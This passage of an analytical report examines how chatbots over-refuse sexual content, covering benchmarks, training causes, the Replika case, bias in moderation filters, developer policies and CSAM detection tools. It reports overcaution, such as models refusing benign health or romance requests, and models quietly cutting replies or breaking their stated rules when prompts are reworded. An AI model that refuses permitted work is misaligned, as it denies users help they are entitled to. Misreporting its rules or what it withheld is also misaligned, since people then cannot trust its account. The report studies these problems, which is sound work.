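Platforms also differ from chatbots in that they publish what users write. FOSTA led platforms to remove advertisements and forums that other people relied on, so each deletion affected readers as well as the writer. A private conversation with a chatbot usually has one reader, so a wrongful refusal does less damage. A lawful request also carries less risk, because an erotic story that nobody else will see can hardly injure a third party. The case for refusing to write it is therefore weaker than the case for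 removing it from a public page. This reasoning doesn't extend to intimate images of real people, because the person depicted has an interest in the image never existing, which is why Britain made creating one a crime.

Several features of AI services, including their scale, make over-refusal worse than these comparisons suggest. OpenAI alone reports more than a billion weekly users. After Craigslist closed its personals, other websites kept their own rules, but a single change to a widely used model can affect patients and novelists in every country at once. Even if each refusal does little harm, the total harm can be large, and some of the people affected will have had nowhere better to ask.

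Refusals are also hard for anyone else to see. Every visitor could see that Craigslist's personals had gone, and Eric Koszyk could show a court which advertisements he had lost. A chatbot refuses in private, so other users don't know it happened. Even the person asking may not know if the model summarises or cuts the material instead of refusing outright. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found such cuts most often in GPT-5's replies, and calls such replies deceptive. That seems fair for a reply that claims to be complete, but too strong for one that openly offers a summary.

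Finally, a refused user can rarely appeal. The user can reword the request, but no one at the company then learns that the first answer was a mistake, and the rewording may look like an attempt to evade the rules. A platform that deletes too much will hear from angry users who know what they posted, while a developer may hear very little and could wrongly conclude that its filters work well.

### Whether refused users go elsewhere

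Opponents of broad refusals often argue that these refusals push users to services with weaker safeguards. Something like this happened to sex advertising in 2018, when researchers could count advertisements disappearing from some sites and appearing on others. But nobody appears to have tracked where people go after a chatbot refuses them.

Alternatives exist, mainly open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them. Some people alter these models to remove their refusals. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who use open models. It recorded 26 remarks arguing that models should not be censored and 24 in favour of role-play, some of it sexual. One woman preferred erotic role-play to pornography, which she found too focused on what men want to see.

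Her reason has nothing to do with a refusal. Others on the forum may well have left ChatGPT because it refused them, but they may also have wanted privacy or lower costs, or enjoyed running their own software. The forum's enthusiasts are also unlike most chatbot users, many of whom would not know how to install a model. The study shows demand for unrestricted systems, which is necessary for displacement, but it does not show that anyone moved because of a refusal.

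Evidence of abuse on less moderated services is stronger, but it mostly shows that the abuse exists, not how common it is. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a paid companion service, built on uncensored open models, that reportedly hosted role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse, although its rules forbid them and it has begun removing them. Fontana and colleagues cite studies of 20 nudification websites and 29 similar apps, many of them aimed at making images of women. This evidence doesn't show what share of users commit abuse or how many had first tried a mainstream system such as ChatGPT, and a service could attract abusers who would never have tried one.

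Bans have not yet closed these services. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban began, though that was far too soon to judge the law. Fontana and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of three forums where people make such images, which found that a new American regulation had not suppressed their activity. A determined abuser whom Grok or ChatGPT refuses can therefore probably find another tool.

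A refusal by a mainstream AI system can prevent some abuse even when users can easily find worse services. Anyone who wanted a nudification site could find one long before December 2025. Yet when Grok's image generation became available inside a popular social network, users produced millions of sexualised pictures within days. Many of those users had presumably never visited a specialist site, so convenience clearly has a large effect on how much abuse occurs.

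If inconvenience deters people who want to abuse someone, it will also deter lawful users such as novelists and patients, many of whom may give up. Critics of refusals would then be overstating displacement to other services and understating unmet need. Researchers could test this by checking whether use of companion services and open models changes when a large developer next changes its rules on sexual content.

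## What AI models wrongly refuse, and whom it affects

Researchers cannot estimate how many patients and novelists give up on chatbots until they know how often chatbots wrongly refuse them. Most tests of false refusals use questions about violence, drugs and crime. Fewer tests cover sexual topics, and many of their results are for models that developers have since replaced.

Some false refusals are hard to defend on any view of what a chatbot should discuss. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reports an August 2024 test in which several models were asked to judge everyday moral statements. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, declined to judge the statement that it is normal for married couples to have sex.

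### How training produces false refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse partly by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Because these requests usually contain alarming words, the model can learn to react to the words instead of the harmful purpose. If most training examples with the word "kill" end in a refusal, and none is about killing weeds, the model may not learn that the word can be harmless. Similarly, if a word for a body part appears in the safety training examples only in requests for abusive images, the model might refuse a patient who uses it.

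Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether the wording of the refusals makes this problem worse. They took four small models with no previous chat training and trained copies of each on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers, plus 256 harmful requests with refusals. A typical refusal opens with a stock apology and then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim made several versions of these refusals, for example by deleting the apology or the explanation. They then tested each copy on harmful requests and on harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon.

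The table gives the share of questions that two of the models answered. The harmless questions come from the public test sets XSTest and OKTest, and the harmful ones from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, in that order.

| Refusals used in training | Llama: harmless answered | Llama: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless answered | Mistral: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and explanation | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% | 49%, 55% | 1%, 0% |
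| Apology only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% | 56%, 53% | 5%, 1% |
| Explanation only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% | 75%, 77% | 4%, 6% |
| Explanation that names the harmful act | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% | 83%, 85% | 6%, 8% |

Deleting the apology raised Llama's score on XSTest from 39% to 71%, and explanations that named the harmful act raised it to 80%. Kim and Kim describe the models' safety as comparable, which is fair for deliberate attempts to trick the models, where the copies trained on explanations alone did about as well as the others. But on MaliciousInstruct, removing the apology increased the share of harmful requests answered from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. Those numbers are small, but a developer worried about CSAM might not accept them.

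The apology seems to cause wrong refusals mainly because its wording is always the same. When Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!", Llama still answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest questions. With 15 differently worded refusals, it answered 55%.

Kim and Kim also tried attaching the apology only to requests that contained one particular word. When that word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "steal", it fell from 64% to 52%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but most of that drop was not specific to the word, because the share also fell to 42% when the apology was attached to any of the other words.

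None of the words they tested was sexual, and their models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. The experiment shows how a model can come to refuse because of a word, but it doesn't measure how much of the over-refusal in commercial chatbots arises this way.

A separate filter can also block harmless requests if the developer sets its threshold low. Anthropic deliberately set low thresholds for the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1, one of its 2026 models, and acknowledges that they will keep blocking some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". Low thresholds can sharply raise refusal rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded a rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions for the earlier Fable 5. Yet Anthropic reports that Fable 5 very rarely refused benign requests in the areas its usage policy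 covers.

Developers can correct such a filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic rewrote its description of what the biology filter should block, listed benign uses in detail and retrained the filter, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests. A filter for sexual content could presumably be improved in much the same way, with the patient's question listed as a benign use.

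### XSTest, OR-Bench and recent models

Most current tests of over-refusal derive from two sets of questions published in 2024. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts that look harmful but are not, including a harder subset of roughly 1,300. Its prompts fall into ten categories, one of which is sexual content.

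Models in early 2024 generally did not over-refuse sexual topics more than other topics. *OR-Bench* found that Claude 3 Opus rejected many harmless prompts in other categories but was less sensitive to sexual ones, and that Mistral Large, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same tendency. Qwen 1.5 72B was the main exception, since sexual content was one of the two categories it was most sensitive to. Gemini 1.5 Pro was sensitive to nearly everything. According to *OR-Bench*, its prompt selection inflates some of its refusal rates, and the full set of prompts is a better guide to normal use.

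Later results are harder to interpret. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, ran XSTest on four models from 2024 and 2025 but reported one refusal rate for safe and unsafe prompts combined. A model that refused every unsafe prompt and no safe one would score 44%. GPT-4.1 scored 41%, DeepSeek-V3.1 38% and Llama 3.3 70B 36%. These scores could mean that the models refused almost no safe prompts, or that they refused some safe prompts and answered some unsafe ones.

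The fourth model, OpenAI's o4-mini, refused 76% of the prompts. If Mittal used all 450 prompts, o4-mini must have refused at least 142 of the 250 safe ones, or 57%, which is a very high rate for a model released in 2025. The scoring may have inflated this rate, because it counted any reply shorter than 30 characters as a refusal.

Mittal also tested models on the harder part of *OR-Bench*, and refusal rates ranged from 30% for Llama to 100% for o4-mini. But the article gives the size of that set as 1,319 prompts in one place and 1,974 in another, so the larger number probably includes some harmful prompts. None of these rates separates sexual prompts from the rest.

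Developers publish results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic puts the model's over-refusal rate "among the lowest" of any recent model. But Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more harmless cybersecurity requests than its predecessor, though it refused malicious ones more reliably.

The summaries of these cards describe over-refusal in words rather than figures and do not single out sexual topics. The developer also decides which requests count as benign. Anthropic's policy bans explicit fiction, so refusing to write it doesn't count as over-refusal, and the company's over-refusal rate could fall to zero without helping the novelist.

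### Whether models follow the rules they state

Mittal's main experiment suggests that chatbots give unreliable answers when asked what they will discuss. For each of 45 categories of harm, Mittal asked the four models five questions about their own policy, such as when they would refuse and whether a fictional setting would change that. Another model sorted the answers into absolute rules, rules with conditions, rules that also depend on how a request is framed, and answers too vague to test. Mittal then sent requests to the same models in fresh conversations and calculated how often their behaviour matched the rule they had stated.

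The match was 80% for o4-mini, 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Llama 3.3 70B. The o4-mini figure excludes 13 categories in which the model gave no testable rule. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories.

In every mismatch, a model answered a harmful request that it should have refused under its own stated rule. Rewording the requests made this much worse. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful prompts but only 23% of the reworded ones. The audit is therefore evidence that models answer harmful requests, not that they over-refuse. It is also less independent than it should be. Mittal used DeepSeek-V3.1 to classify the stated rules and describes it as external, but it was one of the four models tested.

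The stated policies of DeepSeek and Llama were to refuse without exception in more than 70% of categories, but the models often did not refuse. This mismatch could still deter lawful users, such as a patient who asks whether the model can discuss sex, gets a firm no, and leaves without asking a question it would have answered.

### Sexual health, erotica and accounts of sexual violence

Interviews with users are the best evidence that chatbots usually answer patients' questions. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had consulted chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, including contraception, fertility, sexually transmitted infections, menopause and abortion. Fifteen found the chatbots useful, and ten had made health decisions based on the replies. One said a chatbot had given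 her far more information than her doctor had.

Kaleva and colleagues did not count refusals, and they recruited only people who already used chatbots for this purpose, so anyone who gave up after a refusal was less likely to take part. Some participants worried that chatbots might censor information in certain states. But the main barriers the study lists, which include distrust of the answers and the lack of human experience behind them, do not include refusals. If popular chatbots often refused ordinary questions about sexual health, participants would probably have complained about it more in 18 long interviews.

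The interviews also cover consumer products, whereas many other tests use programming interfaces (APIs). Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that chatbots' websites consistently moderate more strictly than their APIs. A low refusal rate in an API test may therefore understate how often ordinary users are refused.

Models do refuse erotica, and they differ greatly in how explicit they will get. Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, gave four models 20 role-play requests in April and May 2025. The requests ranged from watching a sunset together to graphic sex, and most asked the model to play the user's girlfriend.

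- Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20, including the sunset.
- GPT-4o wrote the romantic scenes and steered the user away from anything more explicit.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash went further, with mixed results on explicit requests, but refused all the graphic ones.
- DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent. It sometimes promised to keep things respectful and then described sexual touching in the same reply.

Claude's refusals of the explicit requests fit Anthropic's published ban on erotic chat. But refusing to describe a sunset looks like over-refusal by the company's own standard, since a general ban on sexually explicit content doesn't cover it. Claude was most likely reacting to the girlfriend role rather than to what the user wanted described. Claude offered to help with other creative writing, so the result does not show that it would have refused a love scene between two characters in a novel.

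Twenty prompts are too few to give reliable rates, and developers have since replaced all four models. Lai also asked eight educational questions on subjects such as safe sex and consent. These would have been the most useful comparison with the role-play, but the main text gives no results for them.

The nearest evidence for the survivor who wants help with a court statement comes from therapy conversations. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 counselling transcripts through three filters that developers can attach to a chatbot. OpenAI's filter flagged 2% and Google's ShieldGemma 1%, although the researchers had expected the filters to interfere with painful subjects. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 28%, but about 90% of those flags were for giving specialised advice, which is part of a therapist's job.

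These low rates are reassuring about false refusals, but they do not mean the filters were accurate. OpenAI's filter caught only 9% of the therapist replies that the researchers judged harmful, and ShieldGemma caught 3%. The transcripts covered counselling in general, and the study tested filters, not the chatbots behind them, which can refuse on their own. No one seems to have tested whether a leading chatbot would organise a detailed account of a rape, refuse to, or tone it down without saying so.

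There also appears to be no published test of whether chatbots will give sex workers safety advice, such as how to screen a client or what to put on a list of violent clients. A few hundred prompts developed with sex workers would be enough for a first estimate.

### Which groups false refusals affect

A filter that reacts to words about identity can block people for mentioning who they are. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, audited five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on more than 560,000 texts. For services that give a yes-or-no answer, they measured the effect on each of nine groups as

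*suppression* = *share of harmless texts about the group that the filter flags* / *share of all harmless texts that it flags*.

A score of 2 means that the filter wrongly flags text about the group twice as often as harmless text in general.

Text about sexual orientation, gay or straight, was more likely than other text to be wrongly flagged as sexual. One dataset isolates the effect of identity terms by putting different ones into the same short phrases. On that dataset, OpenAI's filter scored 3.59 for LGBT terms, 1.83 for straight terms, and almost zero for the other seven groups. Anthropic's filter scored below 1 for both LGBT and straight terms, so this kind of bias is avoidable.

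LGBT text was not always the worst affected. On longer texts, mainly summaries of films and television episodes, OpenAI's filter scored 5.05 for text about men, and Anthropic's wrongly flagged about a quarter of it. The researchers read 50 of the longer texts that each service had wrongly flagged. Violence was common in every service's sample, but sexual content featured in half of OpenAI's, compared with 13 of Anthropic's and three of Llama Guard's. The audit is two years old, so current filters may behave differently.

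Chatbots also refuse some people who are trying to reduce abuse. A moderator might ask one to rewrite an insult about gay people in neutral language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models on this task and found that they refused about 3% to 32% of requests, depending on the model and dataset. These figures include replies that did the task but added unwanted moral advice, so the rate of outright refusals was lower.

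The study divided each group's share of the refusals by its share of the original texts. A ratio of 1.2 means that a group targeted in 10% of the insults accounted for 12% of the refusals. The ratio was highest for nationality (1.63) and religion (1.49). It was between 1.16 and 1.30 for sexual orientation, and 0.81 for gender and sex. The models therefore refused to rewrite insults aimed at gay people somewhat more often than the average insult, and insults about gender less often.

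Im and colleagues reduced refusals from 11.78% to 1.09% by translating the English text into Chinese, asking for the rewrite in Chinese and translating the result back. The task was the same, so the refusals must have depended largely on the form of the text. But swear words alone do not explain the refusals, because they appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the refused texts, depending on the dataset.

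In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals change when a prompt mentions a particular kind of person. They told 16 open models to take on one of 15 personas, such as a Black person or a transgender woman, and then do a simple task, such as rating how offensive a text was. Averaged across models and tasks, refusal rates were 14.7% for the Black persona, 12.3% for the white one, about 8% for the transgender ones, and roughly 4% to 5% for "man" and "woman".

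Much of this effect came from older models. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. But refusals rose among Google's Gemma models, from 0.2% for an early 7B model to 13% for a later 9B one. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the influence of personas, and that the choice of model and task matters more.

The study's prompts also assign the identity to the model, not to the user. A model may decline to speak as a Black person and still treat a Black user's question like anyone else's. The tasks had nothing to do with sex, and the study did not test sexual orientation. It therefore provides little evidence on whether patients who mention being transgender are more likely to be refused.

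The harm to each group also depends on where else its members can ask. Liem, Casline and colleagues note in *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* that American schools often leave LGBTQ+ people out of sex education, and that many LGBTQ+ teenagers turn to the internet instead. Fifteen such teenagers tried Roo, a chatbot run by the health organisation Planned Parenthood, and found gaps in its information, particularly on transgender topics. These were missing answers rather than refusals, because Roo draws on a fixed library of answers. When Roo has nothing suitable, it offers a live chat with a health educator, which a general chatbot may not offer a teenager it refuses.

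### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Most of these studies record how models respond to researchers' prompts, which does not show how refusals harm people. The clearest evidence of that harm comes from Replika, an app whose users each talk to an AI companion. About half of them treat the companion as a romantic partner, and in early 2023 paying subscribers could have sexual conversations with it.

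On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. The company strengthened its age checks, but it also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit reacted so strongly that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February.

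In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used software to sort 12,793 posts by tone. The posts came from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. Before the update, the forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards, they had 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day.

To check for a seasonal pattern, the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by one in 2022. It also fell by four points after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023. These comparisons are strong evidence that the removal caused the outcry.

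The posts are weaker evidence for the article's larger claim, that users mourned as if they had lost a partner and that their mental health suffered, because nobody examined the users. Sadness was the most common emotion the software detected after the change, but it was not significantly more common than anger, fear or surprise, and people who had paid $70 a year for a feature had an ordinary reason to be angry. The posts came from 3,784 people, while the app had about 2.5 million users, and those most upset by the change were surely more likely to post.

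In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 users to imagine losing various things and rate how much they would mourn each one, from 0 to 100. Replika scored 64, below a pet (75) but above a favourite car, app or game character. The respondents came from Replika's official forums, so they were probably more attached than most users, and they were rating an imagined loss rather than a real one. Still, their answers suggest that some of the grief on Reddit was sincere.

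Replika's response resembles what Craigslist did in 2018. Within days of a regulator in one country raising a concern about children, Replika's adult users everywhere had lost a lawful feature. The loss was unusual because these users had built a relationship over months and the company changed it without warning. The closest comparison is with people who use a general chatbot as a companion and find that it responds differently after an update.

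## Rules and classifiers that separate consensual adult material from abuse

When Replika removed erotic role-play, it treated sexual content as a single thing that a service either offers or doesn't. A more precise rule would ask four questions about each request:

1. Does the content depict a minor?
2. Does it depict a real person whom others could identify?
3. Has that person consented?
4. Does the user want the system to create sexual content, to transform something the user already has, or to explain something?

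The table turns the answers into decisions. It assumes that the user is an adult.

| Task | Minor depicted? | Identifiable real person? | Consent? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Any answer | Any answer | Not needed | Answer, without graphic detail if the subject is a minor |
| Transform the user's own text | No | Any answer | Not needed | Allow |
| Transform the user's own text | Yes | Any answer | Impossible | Hard: a survivor's account of childhood abuse |
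| Create, or edit an image | No | No | Not needed | Allow |
| Create, or edit an image | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Create, or edit an image | No | Yes | Claimed | Hard: the claim may be false |
| Create, or edit an image | Unclear | No | Not needed | Hard: ambiguous age |
| Create, or edit an image | Yes | Any answer | Impossible | Refuse sexual content; hard for fiction about abuse |

The patient's question about painful sex belongs in the first row, even if it names many body parts. The novelist's love scene involves two fictional adults, so no real person's consent is at stake. The man's request for a sexual image of his colleague fails because the colleague is a real person who has not consented.

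The survivor's statement shows why a system should consider the task as well as consent. The statement describes an identifiable man in a sexual act, and he never agreed to appear in it. A system that checked only for consent would refuse to help her, in effect protecting her attacker.

This works only if "transform" has a narrow meaning. Under the exception for user-supplied text in the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the model may not add new disallowed content or fill in missing parts. A nudify tool also starts from something the user already has, but it adds a naked body that the photograph did not show. Minnesota's law depends on the same distinction. The table therefore groups image editing with creation.

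A model that followed the table would also refuse to write a sex scene about the colleague, though the EU's ban on intimate material probably doesn't cover such a scene. Text usually does less damage than a realistic picture, because readers are less likely to mistake it for a record of a real event. A developer could reasonably allow some writing of this kind, such as satire about a politician.

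### Cases that stay hard

Many fictional characters have no stated age. In text, a model can often resolve this by asking the user or by writing the characters as adults. If a novelist replies that both lovers are 30, the model can accept that unless something else in the scene contradicts it. Someone who wants abusive material could give the same reply and then add details that suggest the characters are children, such as a classroom, so the model has to consider the details as well as the stated age.

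Images need stricter rules. Typing "25 years old" into a prompt doesn't make a sexual picture of someone who looks 12 acceptable. Because missing abuse does such serious harm here, a developer has good reason to refuse even when the chance that a viewer would take the person depicted for a child is fairly low. As a result, artists who draw young-looking adults will lose some lawful work.

Consent is hard to verify because anyone can claim it. A performer who wants to retouch her own nude photographs and a man who wants to digitally undress his former girlfriend in a photograph can both claim to be the person pictured and to consent. Some Grok users said they were the person pictured, and no one could tell from their conversations which of them were telling the truth.

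A rape scene in a novel about adults counts as consensual adult material because the characters are invented and no real person's consent is missing. OpenAI's rule on erotica is stricter and also covers "depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities", with an exception for artistic and other suitable contexts.

Fiction about child abuse is harder still to judge. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user asks for a story in which a high-school freshman has sex with his maths teacher. The model should decline but offer a story, without sexual detail, about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. That rule would have stopped a chatbot from helping to write parts of some serious novels. But anyone can easily present a request as fiction, so people who want sexual depictions of child abuse could also use an exception for fiction. Under OpenAI's rule, a novelist can still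 use the model to write about abuse and its effects on people, which seems a fair compromise.

The rule works worst for an adult who was abused as a child and needs help with a court statement. OpenAI's models may discuss her experience only in non-graphic terms, but a court may need the graphic details, since the charge can depend on exactly what happened. The model could number her paragraphs and suggest an order for them without repeating their text. She would get most of the help she asked for, and the model would produce no new description of abuse.

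### What developers' written rules allow

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the 2025 Model Spec with a version reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two versions "philosophically and practically similar".

The 2025 version sorts disallowed content into three tiers. The strictest, "prohibited", contains only sexual content involving minors, which the model must refuse whether it is fictional or real. The middle tier, "restricted", covers non-sexual content, including weapons instructions and private data. Erotica is in the mildest tier, "sensitive", along with gore, and the model may produce it in appropriate contexts.

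Business customers cannot get either kind of sexual content by instructing the model. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority. The ban on sexual content involving minors is at the highest level, "root", and the limit on erotica is one level below, at "system". OpenAI says neither users nor developers can override rules at these levels. A romance publisher that builds a writing tool on OpenAI's models therefore gets the same partial help as the novelist. The difference between the levels matters mainly to OpenAI, which can vary system-level rules between its own products. In 2025 it said it was exploring ways to let developers and adult users generate erotica.

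Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* requires everyone who builds on its models to follow the same usage policy, which bans sexually explicit content in general. The guidance applies the ban on sexualising minors "in any context, including fiction or roleplay". Anthropic restricts its own consumer services to adults, so the presence of children can't be the main reason for banning explicit fiction there, though outside developers may serve minors if they add safeguards.

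The usage policy fits awkwardly with Anthropic's broader philosophy. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They favour firm rules when errors would be very serious, when judgement may be unreliable, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. The ban on sexualising minors meets all three conditions, but a love scene between invented adults doesn't clearly meet any of them, though a user might try to steer it towards something worse.

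Askell and colleagues also write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially" safe, and they worry that narrow rules can affect a model's behaviour more widely. Their example is a model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the user's interest. It might generalise this into putting its own protection ahead of the user's needs. If they are right, this is another way a ban on erotica could lead a model to refuse the patient.

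Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as emphasising character and virtue. Their approaches are reversed on adult fiction, where OpenAI tells its model to consider the context and Anthropic has a flat ban. The ban has the advantage of being clear, while a novelist using OpenAI's model has to find out what counts as an artistic context.

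Other developers have set different rules. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 banned explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Meta's terms for its Llama 3 models banned the exploitation of children and sexual solicitation but had no general ban on erotica. xAI's policy of January 2025 came closest to the four questions, because it prohibited sexualising children and making pornographic depictions of real people. A year later, Grok produced both kinds of material on an enormous scale. A company with a well-drawn rule can still cause great harm if it doesn't build the filters to enforce it.

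### Classifiers with separate scores

The simplest improvement on a single "sexual content" filter is to score adult content and content involving minors separately. Suppose that a classifier gives each text a score *s* for sexual content and a score *m* for sexual content involving a minor, both between 0 and 1. A single-category filter blocks a text when

*s* > 0.8.

A love scene between adults might have *s* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.01, while a vaguer passage that sexualises a child might have *s* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.5. The single filter blocks the love scene and allows the other passage. If the service instead blocks anything with *m* above 0.1, it allows the love scene and blocks the passage about the child. It can set this threshold very low without affecting most adult fiction, because the threshold no longer applies to sexual content in general.

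These numbers are invented, and real scores overlap more. A classifier may give a high *m* to a scene in which a married couple remember meeting at school, or to an adult in a school-uniform costume. It may give a low *m* to abusers who use coded words for children. Separate scores help with only the first of the four questions, and they don't help a survivor whose account of childhood abuse should score high on both measures.

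A newer kind of classifier can, in principle, consider all four. The company writes its policy in ordinary language, and the model reads the policy with the content and reasons about whether the content violates it. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open-weight model of this type. A developer could give it the decision table almost word for word and change a row without retraining the model. A romance publisher and a homework service could use the same model with different policies.

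OpenAI reports the model's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision *P* is the share of flagged items that really break the policy, and recall *R* is the share of violations that the classifier flags. Then

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The larger version scored 82.9% on a moderation dataset from 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot. If precision and recall were both 82.9%, about one flag in six would be wrong, and the classifier would miss about one violation in six. The general-purpose model of the same size scored 80.4% and 76.7%, so specialised training added only about two and a half points. Both datasets cover moderation in general, so the classifier's accuracy on sexual content could be higher or lower.

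OpenAI acknowledges that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. No amount of reasoning can supply facts the classifier doesn't have, so it can apply a rule about consent perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the man's colleague agreed.

### Checking the prompt and the picture

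An image generator can apply a filter at two points, when it receives the request and when it has finished the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* measures both layers on pictures that a grading model has judged to violate the company's policy, by a consensus of ten judgements. The combined detection rate is

*share caught by the image layer* + *share caught only by the prompt layer*.

Adding a second layer can help less than its own score suggests, because some pictures are hard for both layers. Suppose the image layer catches 90 of 100 violating pictures and the prompt layer catches 60. If their mistakes were unrelated, the prompt layer would catch six of the ten pictures that the image layer missed, for a total of 96. If it catches only two of those ten, the total is 92.

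A pair of filters that blocked every picture would have a detection rate of 100%, so evaluating the filters also requires counting the lawful pictures they block.

Consent is also hard to judge at the image layer, because a realistic nude of an invented adult can look just like one of somebody's colleague. The difference shows up in the request, which may include the colleague's name or photograph. A service that mostly checks finished images will either block all nudity or let some non-consensual intimate imagery through. OpenAI chose to block broadly, and in a letter published by US senator Jeanne Shaheen's office, it described safeguards against generating "erotic, sexual, or otherwise adult images" of any kind, including non-consensual ones.

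### Matching known abuse images

Companies use hash matching to find copies of images that investigators have already confirmed as CSAM. A program reduces each picture to a short code, or hash, which changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. It then compares the hash with a list of hashes of confirmed abuse images. Meta's PDQ, one of the tools listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, produces a 256-bit hash, and two pictures typically count as a match if their hashes differ in no more than 31 bits. A company can run this check without holding the abuse images.

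Hash matching does very little harm to lawful adult material, because an ordinary nude photograph is unlikely to match an image on the list. The main danger is a mistake in the list, which every company using it would repeat. Heavy cropping or editing can also hide a known image from the matching system.

A more serious weakness is that hash matching can't recognise new images, and an AI generator produces a new one every time. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) now offers a separate hash list for AI-made abuse images, which helps stop them from spreading once someone has found them but can't stop a generator from making the first copy.

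NCMEC also runs a programme called Take It Down, which is older than the US law of the same name. It lets people submit the hash of a sexual image taken when they were under 18, without sending anyone the image. OpenAI wrote in its letter that it checks every image upload against these hashes in all its products, though business customers that meet "stringent requirements" may be exempt from scanning. The check wouldn't protect the man's colleague in any case, because he would upload an ordinary photograph of her in her clothes.

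### OpenAI's detection tool of November 2026

To find new abuse images, a company needs a classifier that can recognise abuse it has never seen. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced such a classifier, which NCMEC had helped to train and evaluate. Organisations that pass OpenAI's vetting can use it for free. It also separately indicates whether an image may be AI-made, which could help investigators decide where there may be a real child to find.

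Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

By this estimate, the new tool flags 52 images for every 100 the older one flags and finds about as much abuse, so at least about 48 of the older tool's 100 flags were mistakes. If 20 of the 100 images were abusive, for example, wrong flags would fall from 80 to 32. The new classifier seems better at telling abusive images from lawful ones, rather than just being set to a higher threshold.

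Three companies that tested the tool early reported their own results. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, which is a strong argument against banning people automatically. The two rates are not comparable, because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a ban may require more than one bad image. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. To judge the tool's effect on artists, one would also need to know how many lawful drawings of adults it flagged.

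To get access, an organisation must have people who can examine flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a nonprofit that develops free safety software, offers a program for both tasks. A small company still needs people for the unpleasant work of reviewing, and some of the images they see will be innocent and private, such as a parent's photograph of a child's rash.

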